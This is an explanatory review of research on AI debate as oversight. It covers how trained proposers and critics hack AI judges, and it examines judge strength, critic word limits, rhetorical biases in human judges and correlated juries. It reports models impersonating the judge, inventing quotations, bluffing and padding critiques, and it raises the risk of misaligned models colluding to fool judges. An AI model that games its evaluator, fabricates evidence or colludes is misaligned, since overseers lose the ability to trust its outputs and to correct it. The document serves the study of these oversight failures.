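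In one puzzle, the judge accepted a wrong solution from Alice that included an imagined opponent's remark that "Bob can't find flaws". A boss puts letters numbered 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question is in how many orders the remaining letters might be typed after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first, which gives 128. The correct total is 704, because the secretary could have typed letter 9 before lunch or could receive it after typing some of the others.

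Tricks like this may spread quickly because they work on almost any question. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, a model rewarded for right answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The gap in reward was smaller for a model rewarded by the judge, so learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did.

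### Does a stronger judge prevent hacking?

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. If that were the whole explanation, a developer could avoid the problem by using a judge stronger than the debaters. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this by training two small Qwen models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) to solve school mathematics problems. There was no critic, and in 11 of the 12 pairings the judge was at least as large as the model being trained.

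The table gives results on new problems for five pairings, at the start and after 150 steps of training.

| Judge | Model in training | Answers the judge accepts | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

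The strongest Qwen judge was much harder to fool, but it still accepted more answers without any gain in accuracy. It accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. Average accuracy never rose more than four points above its starting level in any of the 12 pairings. The larger model gained 5.4 points when Wang rewarded it for right answers, so the judge was the obstacle for that model. The smaller model made no detectable gain even with that reward.

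Wang also compared two pairings chosen before most of the runs. A 3B judge trained the 0.5B model, and a 7B judge trained the 1.5B model. The 3B judge had the larger lead over its model, but after about 26 steps it accepted half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. The 7B judge took 90 steps to reach that point. A judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones before training seemed to matter more than its lead. Wang measured this ability by AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Judges with a higher AUC ended up less deeply fooled (a rank correlation of −0.69), but 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of a judge's own quality from that of its lead.

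A judge's size alone is a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation. When the 0.5B model was trained, three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters came to accept 37%, 67% and 85% of the wrong answers they would have rejected at the start.

These results matter for the inverted-capability regime, where the debater is weaker than the judge. Even a debater that may have little to teach the judge can learn to fool it, because it needs only to find errors the judge already makes. Kenton and colleagues found that hacking came faster when they weakened their judge. But this both lowered the judge's quality and widened the capability gap between judge and debater, so either change could explain the result.

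### What a critic changes

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, Bob, who attacks Alice's solution before the judge votes. They trained the same model to play both roles, with opposing rewards.

| Alice's reward comes from | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the right answers. The two-point gain is small and is based on three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher, but acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

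With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is a more useful benefit because developers use an AI judge mainly where they don't know the right answers, so they can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there. The judge's MCC also held up much longer, and Alice stopped impersonating the judge, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

Some of this stability may come from slower learning. The experimenters cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Either change could delay hacking even if Bob's arguments had no effect. To check whether learning had stopped, they matched each version of Alice against slightly older and newer versions of Bob, and vice versa. Bob had largely stopped improving about a quarter of the way through training, and Alice by about 40%, so the steady accuracy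 after that point was not just a slow climb towards an early peak. Accuracy could still collapse under heavier training, and the MCC seems to have declined slowly even with a critic.

Bob's best critiques did what the designers intended. In one problem, Alice minimised an expression by assuming that a quantity could reach the lower limit she had calculated for it. Bob pointed out that at this limit, an equation that needs three positive roots has only one real root. The judge worked through the objection and ruled against Alice.

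Two simpler fixes failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than in the baseline. Requiring Alice to write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

It is less clear whether the critic has to keep learning. Kenton and colleagues call joint training essential because debate did no better than the baseline in preliminary runs with a critic that did not train. They also cite an experiment by other researchers that used best-of-N selection as a stand-in for training. Adding a critic improved accuracy in that experiment, but optimising the critic added little.

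Training also overrode instructions to mislead. The experimenters told Alice to hide a mistake in her solution and give a wrong answer. At first she complied, though she sometimes gave herself away by mentioning the instruction. By the end she solved problems normally, and her peak accuracy was close to that of an Alice who had not been given the instruction. This happened with and without a critic, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The test is a mild one, since a model that had learned to deceive through training might be harder to correct. In their account of the work, Kenton and colleagues warn that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They would therefore use debate in training before relying on it to check answers.

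### The critic's tricks

The critic, Bob, also exploited the judge. In early runs with no limit on critique length, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Alice, the proposer, then had no incentive to be right, since she lost either way, and her accuracy collapsed.

The fix was a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding it. All three limits kept training stable, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. A short limit, however, prevents Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

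Within the limit, Bob still bluffed. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. He found genuine gaps in her reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. He ended up behaving the same way whether he was told to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case he could against Alice, because only the reward affected what he learned.

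The bluffing got worse when the experimenters weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words. Bob then routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Critics not trained to win make things up much less often. Elasky and colleagues found that such critics fabricated objections at rates of 0.8% to 1.7% on logic puzzles and 3% to 10.7% on programming problems.

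With the weakened judge, letting Alice rebut Bob's critique kept the MCC more stable than a critique alone and raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference in early runs. A rebuttal lets Alice point out that she never wrote the words Bob quotes, but she too learned to use capitals and accusations. For invented quotations, a program that searches Alice's solution for the quoted words would take less computation than a rebuttal.

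Similar behaviour appeared in a separate project in 2026. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose and criticise solutions to competition problems, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In both debate formats, the proposer's final accuracy was between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on the right answers. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, the formats gave similar results, probably because that judge could already classify nearly every answer correctly.

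The critic in this project learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer format, it first agreed with the proposer and then attacked the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 steps, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

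The proposer's accuracy nevertheless kept rising. A numerical example shows how this is possible. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 90% | 30% | 86% |
| Late in training | 20% | 5% | 35% |

Late in training, the judge is wrong about most solutions, but a correct solution is still four times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward. The verdicts can therefore still train the proposer after they have become useless for checking an answer. This stops working if the critic wins so often that correct and wrong solutions are equally unlikely to earn a reward, as happened when Bob had no word limit.

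The researchers blamed the critic's incentive to attack every solution, good or bad, and the fact that it speaks last. They suggested penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer shows that a critique is spurious, or having both debaters write their final statements at the same time, but they had tested neither. Alice's rebuttal helped in the other experiment, which fits the idea that speaking last gives the critic an advantage, although the rebuttal also gives the judge more information.

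This project is weaker evidence that debate raises accuracy. The published curves come from one random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the debaters had already largely mastered the problems, so the team had to restrict the debaters' reasoning to leave room for improvement.

Whether the critic's dishonesty matters depends on which outputs the developer deploys. Kenton and colleagues intend to deploy only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob, the critic, to a defence attorney, who should argue as forcefully as possible whatever the truth. On this view, Bob may lie as long as Alice's answers improve. But he is still a poor advocate if arguing forcefully works as well as finding a mistake, because the judge may then miss the subtle errors he is supposed to expose.

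The obvious alternative is to reward Bob using the known answers, which Kenton and colleagues tried in two ways. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when he was rewarded for classifying them correctly, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. He could evidently recognise many errors that he couldn't get the judge to accept. The researchers suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade, or that its verdicts were too noisy for Bob to learn from.

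The rule for deciding the winner may add to this difficulty. The judge has to decide whether Alice's final answer is right, regardless of whether her reasoning is sound. Showing that a step is faulty therefore doesn't prove the answer wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

### Rhetoric and human judges

Human judges can also be manipulated. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI debaters argue over who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote the speeches of one side, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, to exploit a bias. The rewritten speeches used unnecessary jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or an early claim that anchored the reader's view.

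Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for naming the real culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Liu and colleagues did not train the debaters, but they kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none the other way. The speeches selected this way also worked on people. That is worrying if developers use AI judges to train debaters whose arguments people will later read.

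Only one side used the rhetoric in each debate. Two copies of a trained model would probably both learn it, and the effects might largely cancel if their roles were similar. The effects might not cancel between a proposer and a critic, because a confident tone could help an attack more than a defence.

### Would a jury be harder to fool?

In 2026, Voudouris, Witte and Akata called for solutions to judge hacking. As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and a jury of varied judges might reduce the risk. They stress the worst case, meaning the judge's errors on any claim a dishonest debater could steer the debate towards.

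A judge can be wrong much more often when a debater chooses the claims than it is on average. Suppose a judge is wrong about 5% of claims, always the same ones, and a false answer wins if the debate ends on one of them. If Alice is arguing for a false answer and cannot choose where the debate ends, she wins 5% of the time. If she can choose among 20 ways of arguing, each ending on a different claim, there is a 64% chance that at least one ends on a claim the judge gets wrong. Replacing the judge with a majority vote of three judges whose errors are independent lowers the error rate from 5% to about 0.7% of claims.

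| Ways of arguing Alice can choose from | One judge | Three independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 77% |

A jury has fewer weak spots for Alice to exploit, but a debater that searches long enough can still find one. Asking the same judge several times, as Kenton and colleagues did, does not remove that judge's weak spots.

Real juries of AI models are also far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* puts the correlation between errors at 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made of copies of one Qwen3 model, and at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax juries. If K judges have errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

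K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Seven judges with a correlation of 0.95 are therefore worth about 1.04 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.7 about 1.35.

Models from different developers share many mistakes, which limits the benefit of mixing them. Mixed juries in the same study also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent. *SLMJury* (2026) tested ten three-judge juries, and the best was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, at three times the cost. Carro and colleagues got somewhat better results when varied AI judges discussed a debate, and when people's votes were weighted by their confidence.

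Nobody had trained the debaters in those experiments to fool the juries. An experiment with no critic hints at what such training might do. Researchers trained a model on school mathematics using its own verdicts as the reward. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, and a strict panel of three judges accepted 55% of them.

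Retraining the judge during debate training would make its flaws harder for the debaters to exploit, because the judge would keep changing. The trained judges in the 2026 image experiments held up well when they could see the debaters' answers, but those judges had learned from true labels. For questions without known answers, developers would need people to label some of the debates, and those people may fall for the same rhetoric that fools the judge.
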